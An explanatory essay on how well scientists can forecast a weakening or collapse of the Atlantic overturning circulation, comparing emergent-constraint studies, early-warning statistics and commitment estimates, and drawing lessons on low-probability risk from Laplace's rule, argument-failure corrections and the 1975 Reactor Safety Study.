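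Bonan and colleagues then followed the same steps as in the five-model example. They took today's strength mainly from ECCO, an ocean model that its developers adjust until it agrees closely with observations. ECCO's value of 15.3 ± 1.2 Sv gave a weakening of 4 ± 1.5 Sv, and the RAPID moorings' value of 16.7 ± 1.4 Sv gave a weakening of 5 ± 2 Sv. They summarised the results as a weakening of 3 to 6 Sv, or 18 to 43%, whatever the emissions scenario.

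| | Bonan and colleagues | Portmann's team |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day measurements | AMOC strength | AMOC strength, and surface temperature and salinity in several zones |
| Where the flow counts | Wherever it is strongest, north of 30°S and below 500 m | At 26°N |
| Periods compared | 1981–2010 and 2071–2100 | 1850–1900 and 2091–2100 |
| Meaning of the ± | One standard deviation | 90% range |
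| Effect on the models' average | Less weakening | More weakening |

The studies disagree less than they seem to. If Bonan and colleagues had given a 90% range for the estimate based on RAPID, it would have run from about 1.7 to 8.3 Sv, or 10% to 50% of the present flow. That overlaps with Portmann's range of 43% to 59%. Portmann's team also counts any weakening before 1981 and runs the models closer to 2100.

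Most of the gap seems to come from the choice of measurements. The 2024 version of Portmann's study tried both options with the same models and periods. Using only the AMOC's measured strength as a predictor, it projected a 36% weakening, the same as the models' average. Adding temperature and salinity raised this to 56%. Researchers project less weakening when they correct the models' errors in circulation strength, as Bonan and colleagues did, and more when they also correct the errors in South Atlantic salinity.

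Neither ± range includes uncertainty about which measurements to use. Constraints on climate sensitivity have the same problem. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) compared four published constraints and found that one implied a higher sensitivity and another a much lower one, with distributions "not compatible in any sense".

Outside experts disagree about how much Portmann's result settles. In Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good* (2026), Rahmstorf said the study showed "very convincingly" that the simulations with the strongest decline are the most realistic. Laura Jackson, an AMOC specialist at the UK Met Office, told Live Science that it is still an open question which projections are most likely. The conflicting result from Bonan and colleagues supports Jackson's view, since two reasonable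 constraints on the same archive gave central estimates of roughly 30% and 51%.

### The 51% is not the chance of a collapse

After Portmann's study came out, Channel 4 News told viewers that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown this century at over 50%. The 51% in the study is the expected size of the weakening, not the probability of a collapse. The website climatetippingpoints.info traces the confusion to Rahmstorf's informal estimate, reported in the same news coverage, that a shutdown is more than 50% likely.

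The study's 90% range of ±8 points leaves out any error that the models share, so a probability of collapse calculated from it would be just as misleading. Researchers often count a weakening of about 80% as a collapse. The range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts 80% six standard deviations above the central estimate and would make the chance of reaching it by 2100 practically zero.

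The study does bear on collapse indirectly. Drijfhout and colleagues proposed that a flow below about 10 Sv in 2100 is an early sign of shutdown. A 51% loss from 18.1 Sv leaves about 9 Sv, which is below that level, while the RAPID-based estimate by Bonan and colleagues leaves nearly 12 Sv, which is above it. If the 10 Sv rule is even roughly right, the choice between the two constraints matters a great deal for forecasts of the centuries after 2100.

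### Errors that every model shares

The leave-one-out test measures how well the models predict one another. Suppose that all five models in the worked example omit meltwater that will weaken the real AMOC by a further 3 Sv. Adding the meltwater would raise every model's projected weakening by 3 Sv and move the line up by the same amount. The misses in the leave-one-out test would not change, so the test would not detect the omission. The right forecast would be 9.4 Sv, almost two standard deviations above the published 6.4 ± 1.6 Sv.

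This is a realistic worry for the AMOC. Bonan and colleagues acknowledge that the relation they rely on could change because of the missing meltwater, or because of a freshwater bias that may make the models too stable.

Other shared errors may work in the opposite direction. In *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026) ask whether the AMOC collapses too easily in the CMIP6 models. Besides the models' suspected oversensitivity to aerosols, they point out that the measured AMOC shows no clear long-term decline and that some models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. Nearly all the models lack the densest of the deep water that should flow south of the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, so their water is too light at the bottom of the regions where deep mixing occurs. Real eddies, which most models only approximate, might also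 trap heat near the surface or change the routes fresh water takes to those regions.

Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks want researchers to check whether the models are too unstable, because a collapse in so many of them would be very worrying if the models are right. They don't claim that the models probably are too unstable. Portmann's team suspects that some models are too stable. A low leave-one-out error can't settle either question, because both are about how the models as a group differ from the real ocean.

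Similar models can also make the test easier than predicting the real Atlantic. If two models share most of their code and a researcher removes one, the other is still there to help predict it, whereas no model in the archive resembles the real Atlantic that closely.

### Relations that appear by chance

Climate models produce thousands of quantities that a researcher could compare with the future AMOC, and some will correlate with it by chance. If a researcher tests 20 independent, irrelevant quantities and accepts any relation that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, the probability of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

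Chance correlations are more likely when models are not independent. Among 30 independent models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in about one case in 200. If shared code makes the 30 models equivalent to only eight independent ones, this would happen in about one case in five.

Leave-one-out testing helps only if the researcher chooses the predictors without looking at the model being left out. Someone who searches all 30 models for good predictors and then removes the models one at a time has already used each of them to choose the predictors. Portmann's team chose quantities already known to influence the AMOC, which makes coincidence less likely, but they still had some freedom in drawing the zones.

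A new generation of models is a stricter test, because nobody could have used it to find the relation. Several constraints on climate sensitivity have done poorly on this test. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) discusses a study in which Schlund and colleagues applied constraints found in CMIP5 to CMIP6. The constraints predicted the newer models' sensitivity less well and generally gave higher values than before. The test was reasonably fair, since most of these constraints involve clouds and many modelling groups had written new cloud code between the two rounds. Nobody has yet tested Portmann's and Bonan's constraints on a new generation of models.

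### Relations that change with the climate

A relation can be real and still stop holding as the ocean changes. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship*, tested this on the disputed patch south of Greenland that has not warmed with the rest of the ocean. In simulations with the American model CESM2, the amount of relative cooling for each sverdrup of weakening depended on how strong the circulation was:

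| AMOC strength | Relative cooling per sverdrup lost |
|---|---|
| Above 20 Sv | 0.09 °C |
| 11.5 to 20 Sv | 0.31 °C |
| Below 11.5 Sv | 0.12 °C |

A relative cooling of 1 °C would therefore indicate a loss of about 11 Sv in the strongest range but only about 3 Sv in the middle one. The difference comes mainly from changes in clouds, water vapour and air temperature above the patch. Four other models showed the same three stages, though the transitions came at different strengths.

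Models in the CMIP6 archive start from very different AMOC strengths, so some may be in the first stage today while others are already in the second. The same error in sea surface temperature could then mean different things in different models, and a single line fitted to all of them would hide the difference. Fan and colleagues did not test Portmann's constraint, whose largest correction comes from salinity, which may behave differently from temperature. Their finding is a more direct problem for studies that reconstruct the past AMOC from temperature alone.

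Fan and colleagues also found a possible new constraint. Across 15 models, the year in which temperature became most sensitive to the AMOC ranged from 2021 to 2067 and explained 80% of the variance in the patch's temperature in 2090–2100. But they calculate the sensitivity over 40-year windows, so measurements could not confirm even the earliest peak until about 2040.

### How much a physical explanation helps

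Bonan and colleagues argue, with good reason, that a constraint needs a solid understanding of the mechanism behind it. A mechanism leads to further predictions that researchers can check. If weak stratification links a strong AMOC to a large decline, density should change at greater depths in the models with a strong AMOC, and they found that it does. A coincidental correlation would be unlikely to pass that check. They also replaced the straight line with a curved relation derived from their equation and again got a weakening of about 4 ± 1.5 Sv.

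The equation still has an empirical part, a constant that links north–south density differences to east–west ones. Bonan and colleagues set it to 0.5, but theory gives little guidance about its value, so *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater in a strongly eddying ocean* (2026), which uses the same relation, estimates it from model output. Having a plausible mechanism can't decide between the two constraints either, because Portmann's also has one, the salt-advection feedback, and both mechanisms could operate in the same ocean.

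An explanation of why the models differ is also not evidence that the real ocean follows the relation found across them. A forecaster can allow for this by stating her confidence in the physical argument and widening the range accordingly, as *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* does for climate sensitivity. If she gives even odds that Portmann's relation holds for the real Atlantic, and would otherwise fall back on the unconstrained models, her expected weakening is about 42%, halfway between 32% and 51%. The standard deviation is about 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for the constrained estimate and 22 for the unconstrained models, so most of the apparent gain in precision is lost.

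Researchers could raise or lower those odds by testing the mechanism against evidence from outside the group of models. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose comparing the models in which the AMOC collapses with those in which it survives, to see whether they differ in stratification or in the strength of the salt feedback. Researchers would then check both groups against measured profiles of temperature and salinity, and against finer models that simulate eddies directly. Unlike a leave-one-out test, this could expose an error that all the coarse models share. But gridded ocean observations are typically too coarse to resolve the eddies around the regions of deep mixing, so they are weakest in one of the places where the models are most in doubt.

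## Can a slow collapse be recognised before it is irreversible?

Measurements of today's Atlantic have not shown which models to trust. Some researchers therefore search the measurements for signs that the circulation is becoming unstable, which doesn't require a detailed ocean model. A slow catastrophe should suit this approach because it leaves decades to collect data. But the signs can help prevent a collapse only if they appear early enough for governments to respond before it becomes unavoidable.

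### How a system slows down before it tips

As Stommel's brisk circulation nears its tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from each disturbance, because the feedbacks that restore it barely outweigh those that weaken it. Scientists call this critical slowing down. A marble behaves similarly in a bowl that is getting shallower. It takes longer to roll back after a nudge, and the same nudges carry it farther from the centre.

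For small disturbances, the standard equation is

dx = −α(x − μ)dt + σdB

Here x is the strength of the circulation, μ is its resting value and α is the rate at which it returns there. The last term stands for random pushes from the weather, and σ sets their size. Without the pushes, a displacement would shrink by a factor of e^(−αt) after a time t. With them, x keeps fluctuating around μ, and

variance = σ²/(2α)

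autocorrelation = e^(−αΔt)

The autocorrelation is the correlation between consecutive measurements, taken a time Δt apart. As α, the rate at which the system recovers from a disturbance, falls towards zero, the variance and autocorrelation both rise, so an analyst can look for signs of an approaching tipping point without knowing where it is.

The table uses σ² = 0.3 and monthly measurements of a temperature index. The starting values are close to the estimates for the Atlantic in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023).

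| Return rate α | Variance | Autocorrelation | Distance to the threshold already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per year | 0.05 | 0.78 | None |
| 1.5 per year | 0.10 | 0.88 | 75% |
| 0.75 per year | 0.20 | 0.94 | 94% |

The last column assumes a tipping point like Stommel's, where α falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Halfway there, the variance has risen by only 41%, so most of the signal comes after that point.

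Researchers have tried the method on ancient climate changes. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes a test on sediment from the tropical Pacific that gave an "excellent prediction" of the shift from a greenhouse to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago. But such tests use records already known to lead up to a transition, so they can't show how often the method gives a false alarm.

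The method can also miss a collapse. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that random disturbances can push a system across the boundary to another state while its original state still exists. Such a system does not have to slow down first. The two collapses in NASA's ensemble, which researchers traced to chance variations in sea ice, may have happened partly in this way.

### Predicting the year of collapse

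Niklas Boers's *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021) uses sea surface temperature in the subpolar gyre, a ring of currents south of Greenland, to get a longer record than the moorings provide. Boers found significant upward trends in the warning indicators, which suggested that the circulation had been losing stability. He treated global temperature as the force pushing the circulation towards a threshold. Esclapez and colleagues caution that studies of this type cannot reliably give the probability of a collapse by a particular date.

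Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, of the University of Copenhagen, went further and estimated the date. From monthly temperatures for 1870 to 2020, they took the gyre's departure from its seasonal average and subtracted twice the global one, to remove the effect of global warming. They then fitted the equation

dx = −[A(x − m)² + λ]dt + σdB

When λ is negative, this system has a stable state and an unstable one, at m ± √(|λ|/A). The two states merge and disappear when λ reaches zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that λ stayed constant until 1924 and then rose linearly, and calculated when it would reach zero. To estimate the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and repeated the calculation on each.

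Their best estimate is 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109 after an *Author Correction* (2025). The preprint gave an interval of 2034 to 2128, and the original journal article gave 2025 to 2095. The choice of index changes the result more than these revisions did. Subtracting the global temperature once instead of twice moves the best estimate to 2123 and the interval to 2075 to 2288.

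Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also calculated that, with a 50-year window of data, a rise in variance is reliably detectable only after the system has covered about 56% of the distance to the threshold. After about 85%, random disturbances would typically tip the system within 50 years, so a window of that length is too slow to be useful. A second version of their method puts the threshold in 2057, which would make the 50-year window useful from about 1998 to 2037.

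However, they assign each result to the middle of its window, so a reliable warning dated 1998 would need data up to 2023, only 34 years before the threshold. A single record can cross the line sooner by chance, and theirs did so in the window centred on about 1970.

### A good fit without a tipping point

Boers later joined the critics of the predicted date. In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) object that the fitted equation has a tipping point for every choice of its parameters, so fitting it to any record produces a date. They do not dispute that the AMOC could collapse or that it may already have lost stability.

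They replaced the squared term with a cubic formula that allows a tipping point but does not require one. The cubic formula fitted the temperature index at least as well, and its best fit showed the circulation weakening smoothly with no collapse. They then used the formula to generate artificial records, none of which was heading for a collapse. About 75% of them still passed the Ditlevsens' test for rising variance and autocorrelation, and the original method typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century.

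This makes the warning weak evidence for choosing between the two equations. Even if every record heading for a collapse passed the test, a pass would multiply the odds of a collapse by only 1/0.75, or about 1.3, which would raise a 50% probability to 57%.

Morr and colleagues also tested the 95% confidence interval on simulated records with known tipping dates. The interval should contain the true date at least 95% of the time. In one unfavourable case it almost never did, and after they improved the code it did so 45% of the time. The original procedure penalises small values of A, which keeps the interval short. Without the penalty, the interval for the real index runs from 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with the improved code.

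The temperature index also has problems. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global warming because they estimated that the gyre would otherwise warm twice as fast as the world's oceans. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes warmed at almost exactly the global rate. They also found that the calculation of the index left out a step in weighting the data by area and included places covered by sea ice. After they corrected both errors, the index no longer showed a significant warning under the original test.

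The critics make a convincing case against the date but a weaker one against a loss of stability, and they don't claim to have shown that the circulation is safe.

### No slowing down in 27 models

If some process other than a weakening AMOC can produce the warning signs, it might also produce them in climate models. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues, 2026) looked for the warning signs in simulations of 1850 to 2014 by 27 CMIP6 models. It applied three indicators of critical slowing down to the temperature index and to the simulated flow at 26.5°N and 35°N.

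None of the models showed slowing down in the temperature index, although observations do. Most models showed none in the flow either, but some runs did show it there, even under a strict significance test. Ben-Yami and colleagues therefore recommend using several runs of each model.

They interpret the mismatch as a sign that the real AMOC has changed and may be losing stability. The models simulate winds, clouds and air pollution as well as the ocean, and none of these produced the signal. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also favours a loss of stability, as do van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*. Their warning signal is the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In their model, this transport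 reaches a minimum before the collapse, and estimates for the real ocean suggest that it is heading towards that minimum. They proposed this signal partly because the usual statistical signals depended on which years before the collapse they analysed.

If the real circulation is losing stability and the simulated ones are not, the models may be too stable, as Valdes suspected. But the circulation in a model that shows no critical slowing down up to 2014 can still collapse later. Drijfhout and colleagues found shutdowns in all nine CMIP6 models they could follow beyond 2100 under high emissions. Either those models were still too far from a threshold in 2014 to show the signal, or their shutdowns do not follow the pattern that the indicators detect. In either case, a reassuring result from the historical period would be poor evidence of safety.

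The third possibility is that the index is misleading. Sailors took few temperature measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset used by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fills gaps in a way that pulls sparse data towards the average. According to Morr and colleagues, this lowers the variance in the early decades and so creates an artificial increase later. Models have complete temperature fields from the first month, so their lack of a signal can't rule out this explanation unless researchers remove and refill simulated data in the same way.

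A genuine signal might also come from the gyre alone. If deep mixing there stopped, the region could cool abruptly without a collapse of the whole AMOC. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* cites a 36% likelihood of such a cooling, estimated from CMIP6 models. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that either the gyre or the AMOC has weakened.

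These explanations can all be partly true. The comparison with models is good evidence against the physical alternatives that the models represent well, but the most damaging criticism is about the measurements. Repeating the test with several temperature datasets would help, because the predicted tipping dates differ by thousands of years between datasets.

### How long a trend takes to emerge

Direct measurements of the current avoid the problems of the temperature index, but the record is short. The time of emergence is how long a record must be before a trend stands out from natural variation. If yearly values scatter independently around a straight line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope after T years is about

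s × √(12/T³)

If s is 1.4 Sv for the AMOC and the real decline is 0.5 Sv per decade, the expected slope passes the usual 90% test after 29 years. Natural swings that last several years make neighbouring values similar, so each new year adds less information. With a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, the wait becomes about 42 years. Halving the trend multiplies the wait by about 1.6. At the end of any of these waits, the estimated slope has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because random variation may make the measured decline smaller than the real one.

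*Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* reviews work by Lobelle and colleagues, who estimated that the RAPID moorings would need a record of 29 to 67 years to detect a decline. The record began in 2004, so the wait could last until 2071. With the 22 years collected so far and s = 1.4 Sv, a decline would have to be nearly 0.8 Sv per decade to pass the test. Bonan and colleagues project an average weakening of 0.3 to 0.7 Sv per decade, so the absence of a clear trend today is compatible with their forecast.

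Detecting a decline is easier than detecting a loss of stability. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse in a fully coupled climate model* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reported critical slowing down, a sign of declining stability, up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### Commitment before collapse

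The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) may become committed to collapse before oceanographers can detect a clear trend. Philip Holden of the Open University, Tim Lenton and colleagues estimated the chance that it is already committed. They posted their study to the preprint server EarthArXiv in June 2026, and it had not yet passed peer review when Thorsson reported on it in July (Thorsson, 2026, *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*).

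Simms (2026) describes the experiment in New Scientist. Each simulation lasts 300 years, with Greenland melting at a constant rate throughout. The peak in emissions varies between simulations, in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2135, and emissions then fall to net zero over 35 years. The overturning counts as collapsed when it no longer carries heat to high latitudes.

With emissions peaking in 2025, the chance of collapse was 10% if Greenland added 54 millimetres to sea level by 2100, and 23% if it added 274 millimetres. Spread evenly over 75 years, these amounts are about 0.008 and 0.04 Sv of fresh water, far less than the 0.3 Sv that Baker and colleagues added in their experiments. These estimates of "already committed" collapse allow for another 35 years of falling emissions, rather than an immediate stop.

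Simms puts the ensemble at 21 simulations, while Thorsson writes of "large ensembles". Fourteen peak dates and at least two melt rates make at least 28 combinations, so 21 single runs could not cover each combination once, let alone supply a probability for each. The 21 may refer to versions of the model or to groups of runs. Without the number of runs per scenario, nobody can calculate the sampling error of the 10% and 23% figures.

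In these simulations, the collapse came an average of 84 years after commitment, with the earliest collapse around 2060. If emissions continued for ten years past commitment, the average lag fell to 57 years. For most of that time, Europe could still have a weakened but working circulation, even though the assumed emissions cuts could no longer prevent its collapse.

Other scientists doubt that the percentages apply to the real ocean. The model's grid cells span 5° of latitude and longitude, compared with about 1° in many current models. Jonathan Baker of the Met Office told Simms that this makes it less sensitive than some other models and might affect its estimates of risk. Lenton said finer models might, if anything, raise the estimates.

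The effect of meltwater is also disputed. *Greenland Meltwater Increases Future AMOC Weakening* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026) describes a model in which meltwater had little effect before 2100 and never caused an irreversible collapse. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland Ice Sheet melt in global climate overshoot scenarios* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the AMOC remained reversible under changing carbon dioxide even while Greenland kept melting. The range of 10 to 23% comes from one model under two assumptions about meltwater, and models differ from each other by more than that.

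The lag between commitment and collapse is more useful than the percentages for judging a warning sign. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, report that the simulated Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. A jump that large would be much easier to notice than a slow change in variance. But if the real lag is anything like 84 years, a warning a few decades before the collapse would come after commitment.

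### When waiting is reasonable

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision and if the delay adds little risk. In a simple version of the choice, acting now costs c, and waiting has a probability q of showing that the action is unnecessary. The delay raises the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cost L. Leaving aside other costs and benefits of delay, waiting is worthwhile if

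q × c > Δp × L

In Holden's model, the chance of collapse rises from 10% if emissions peak in 2025 to 80% if they do not start to fall until 2100. That is an average of about 9 percentage points per decade, although the rise need not be steady. If a collapse would cost 20 times as much as cutting emissions, the expected cost of a decade's delay is about 1.9 times the cost of the cuts. Waiting would therefore be a mistake even if the new evidence were certain to show that the cuts were unnecessary.

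If the model exaggerates the added risk twentyfold, the expected cost of waiting falls to about 0.09c. Waiting would then be worthwhile if there were more than a 9% chance that the next decade's evidence would justify cancelling the cuts. A chance that high seems optimistic for the AMOC. By 2036, the moorings will have run for 32 years, and they may still not show whether there is a trend. A flat record would not rule out a threshold, and even a clear trend would not locate it. Emissions cuts also have benefits unrelated to the AMOC, which further weakens the case for delay.

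Waiting is easier to defend for some measures that limit the damage. A country can postpone replacing its heating systems or changing its crops until a collapse looks more likely, provided it can finish the work within the warning time. Governments can still adapt during the lag between the point when a collapse becomes unavoidable and the collapse itself. That lag averages 84 years, but a project that takes 40 years would finish too late for the earliest collapse in Holden's simulations.

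## How much confidence can be claimed without a comparable case?

A government deciding whether to wait for better evidence needs to know how far to trust numbers like the 10% chance of collapse in Holden's model, and it has no list of past collapses to compare them with. The Atlantic circulation has kept running for as long as people have observed it, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

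### What an absence of events shows

Suppose an event has not happened in 100 years of records, and its chance p is the same every year. The probability of 100 years without the event is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If p were 3%, that probability would be only about 5%, so a statistician can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3%. This is the same 3/n limit as for n model runs without a collapse. It holds because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

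This limit separates the values of p that fit the record from those that don't, but it does not give a best estimate. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace does. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable at the start, updated those probabilities on the record, and took the average of p. After n years without the event, that average is 1/(n + 2). For 100 years it is 1/102, or just under 1%.

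Laplace's starting assumption strongly affects the answer. It gives the event a 50% chance in the first year, and after a quiet century it still implies a 50% chance of at least one event in the next hundred years. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, halves the yearly estimate after the same quiet century to 0.5%.

Both formulas fail when the danger is growing. If the yearly risk has risen by 5% a year, most of the century was much safer than today, so its total risk equals that of only 21 years at today's level. The 95% limit on today's yearly risk is then about 14% instead of 3%. If the danger begins only beyond a level of warming that the world hasn't reached, the years without a catastrophe provide no evidence about it.

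For slow catastrophes, the delay between commitment and visible collapse also weakens the evidence from a record without collapses. In Holden's simulations, the lag averaged 84 years. If it were always that long, a century without a visible collapse would rule out commitment only in the first 16 years. Even if the yearly chance of commitment had never changed, the upper limit on it would be about 17%.

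Some catastrophes would also leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that a record free of such catastrophes is misleading. Imagine 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, and suppose that a catastrophe wipes out all life on 900 of the dangerous planets. Observers on the other 100 find no such catastrophe in their history, just like observers on the safe planets. If everyone who can look at the record must find it clean, a clean record seems to show nothing about the risk.

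Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One reason to doubt it is that 1,000 of the 1,100 surviving planets are safe, so an observer who knows only that she lives on one of the 2,000 planets should be about 91% confident that hers is safe. The dispute is over whether she may count her own existence as evidence. It matters for extinction risks but hardly for an Atlantic collapse, which plenty of people would survive to record.

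### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists who cannot count events often calculate the risk from theory instead, and the result can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a result is conditional. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability a planner needs is

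P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, with a probability of one in a thousand. The flawed case therefore contributes a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the sound case adds only about one in a billion. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

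Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support such a number, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

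Estimates of how often scientific arguments fail are necessarily rough. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. People also make mistakes in simple calculations. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

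To make the chance of error easier to judge, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the question at hand. A climate model can be adequate for forecasting global temperature but not for forecasting the point at which the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) tips. Physicists have little doubt about the basic theory of fluid motion, and modellers check their code, so most of the doubt about AMOC forecasts concerns whether the models are adequate. *The Probability of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) examines whether current Earth system models are fit to represent the AMOC's stability.

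For illustration, suppose the three parts have probabilities of 99%, 70% and 99%, which makes P(A) about 69%, and that collapse would have a 20% chance if the argument failed. A calculated risk of 1% then becomes about 7%, and one of 70% becomes about 55%. Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters mainly for very small probabilities, which is true when serious errors are rare. When the model has a 30% chance of being inadequate, the correction also matters for moderate probabilities, and it can lower a risk as well as raise it.

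The formula's weakness is that P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, has to be guessed. Changing the guess from 20% to 5% would lower the corrected risk from 7% to about 2%. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are rarely available, but they argue that even crude ones should change how people interpret a very small risk estimate.

They also answer the objection that some chance of error always remains by pointing out that a second, independent argument shrinks it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the one-in-a-billion example, the corrected risk would fall to about two in a billion. But independence is hard to get, and thirty climate models that share code and omit the same meltwater do not count as thirty independent arguments.

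### A calculated risk that met the record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) forecast how often the fuel in an American power reactor would melt, and enough time has passed to compare that forecast with events. Commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the yearly risk was below 1.5% per reactor. Experts had offered much lower numbers. In 1957, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials polled experts on an accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed. They arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

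The study tried to get a better estimate by breaking an accident into parts for which data existed. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. For example, if pipes burst once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core melts this way once in 100,000 reactor-years. Sixty people spent three years working through thousands of such paths.

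The total came to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction and thought it unlikely that the team had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

Multiplying failure probabilities requires either independent failures or a good estimate of how one failure makes another more likely. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, illustrates the danger of assuming independence with the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years, but a tsunami disabled 12 at once in 2011.

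In an independent review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study had treated common causes of failure inadequately, but it had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers were certain, however, that its range of uncertainty was too narrow. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed. Nobody can prove that a list of accident paths is complete, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider this limitation still more serious for AI systems.

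Others thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average could be too low by at most a factor of four and was probably too high by a factor of 12. It agreed that the uncertainty range was too narrow, by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), who was a lawyer for the NRC's staff and not the Lewis who led the review, sent the statement to a licensing appeal board in early March. On 28 March, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

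Whether the later record refutes the estimate depends on which accidents and reactors are counted. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.19 accidents in the roughly 3,840 reactor-years of the US record and 0.76 in the 15,247 reactor-years worldwide up to 2012. The last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as occurred if the estimate was right and accidents are independent.

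| What is counted | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance if the 1975 estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| Worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 4% |
| Worldwide: Raju's longer list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Worldwide: Raju's longer list, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |

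Raju's longer list adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He counts Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted, and each contributed operating years to the total. That is the right way to calculate a rate per reactor, but the three accidents were not independent, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all. The last row therefore makes the case against the estimate look stronger than it is. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count only three to five accidents. They call the gap between calculated and observed rates worrying but warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

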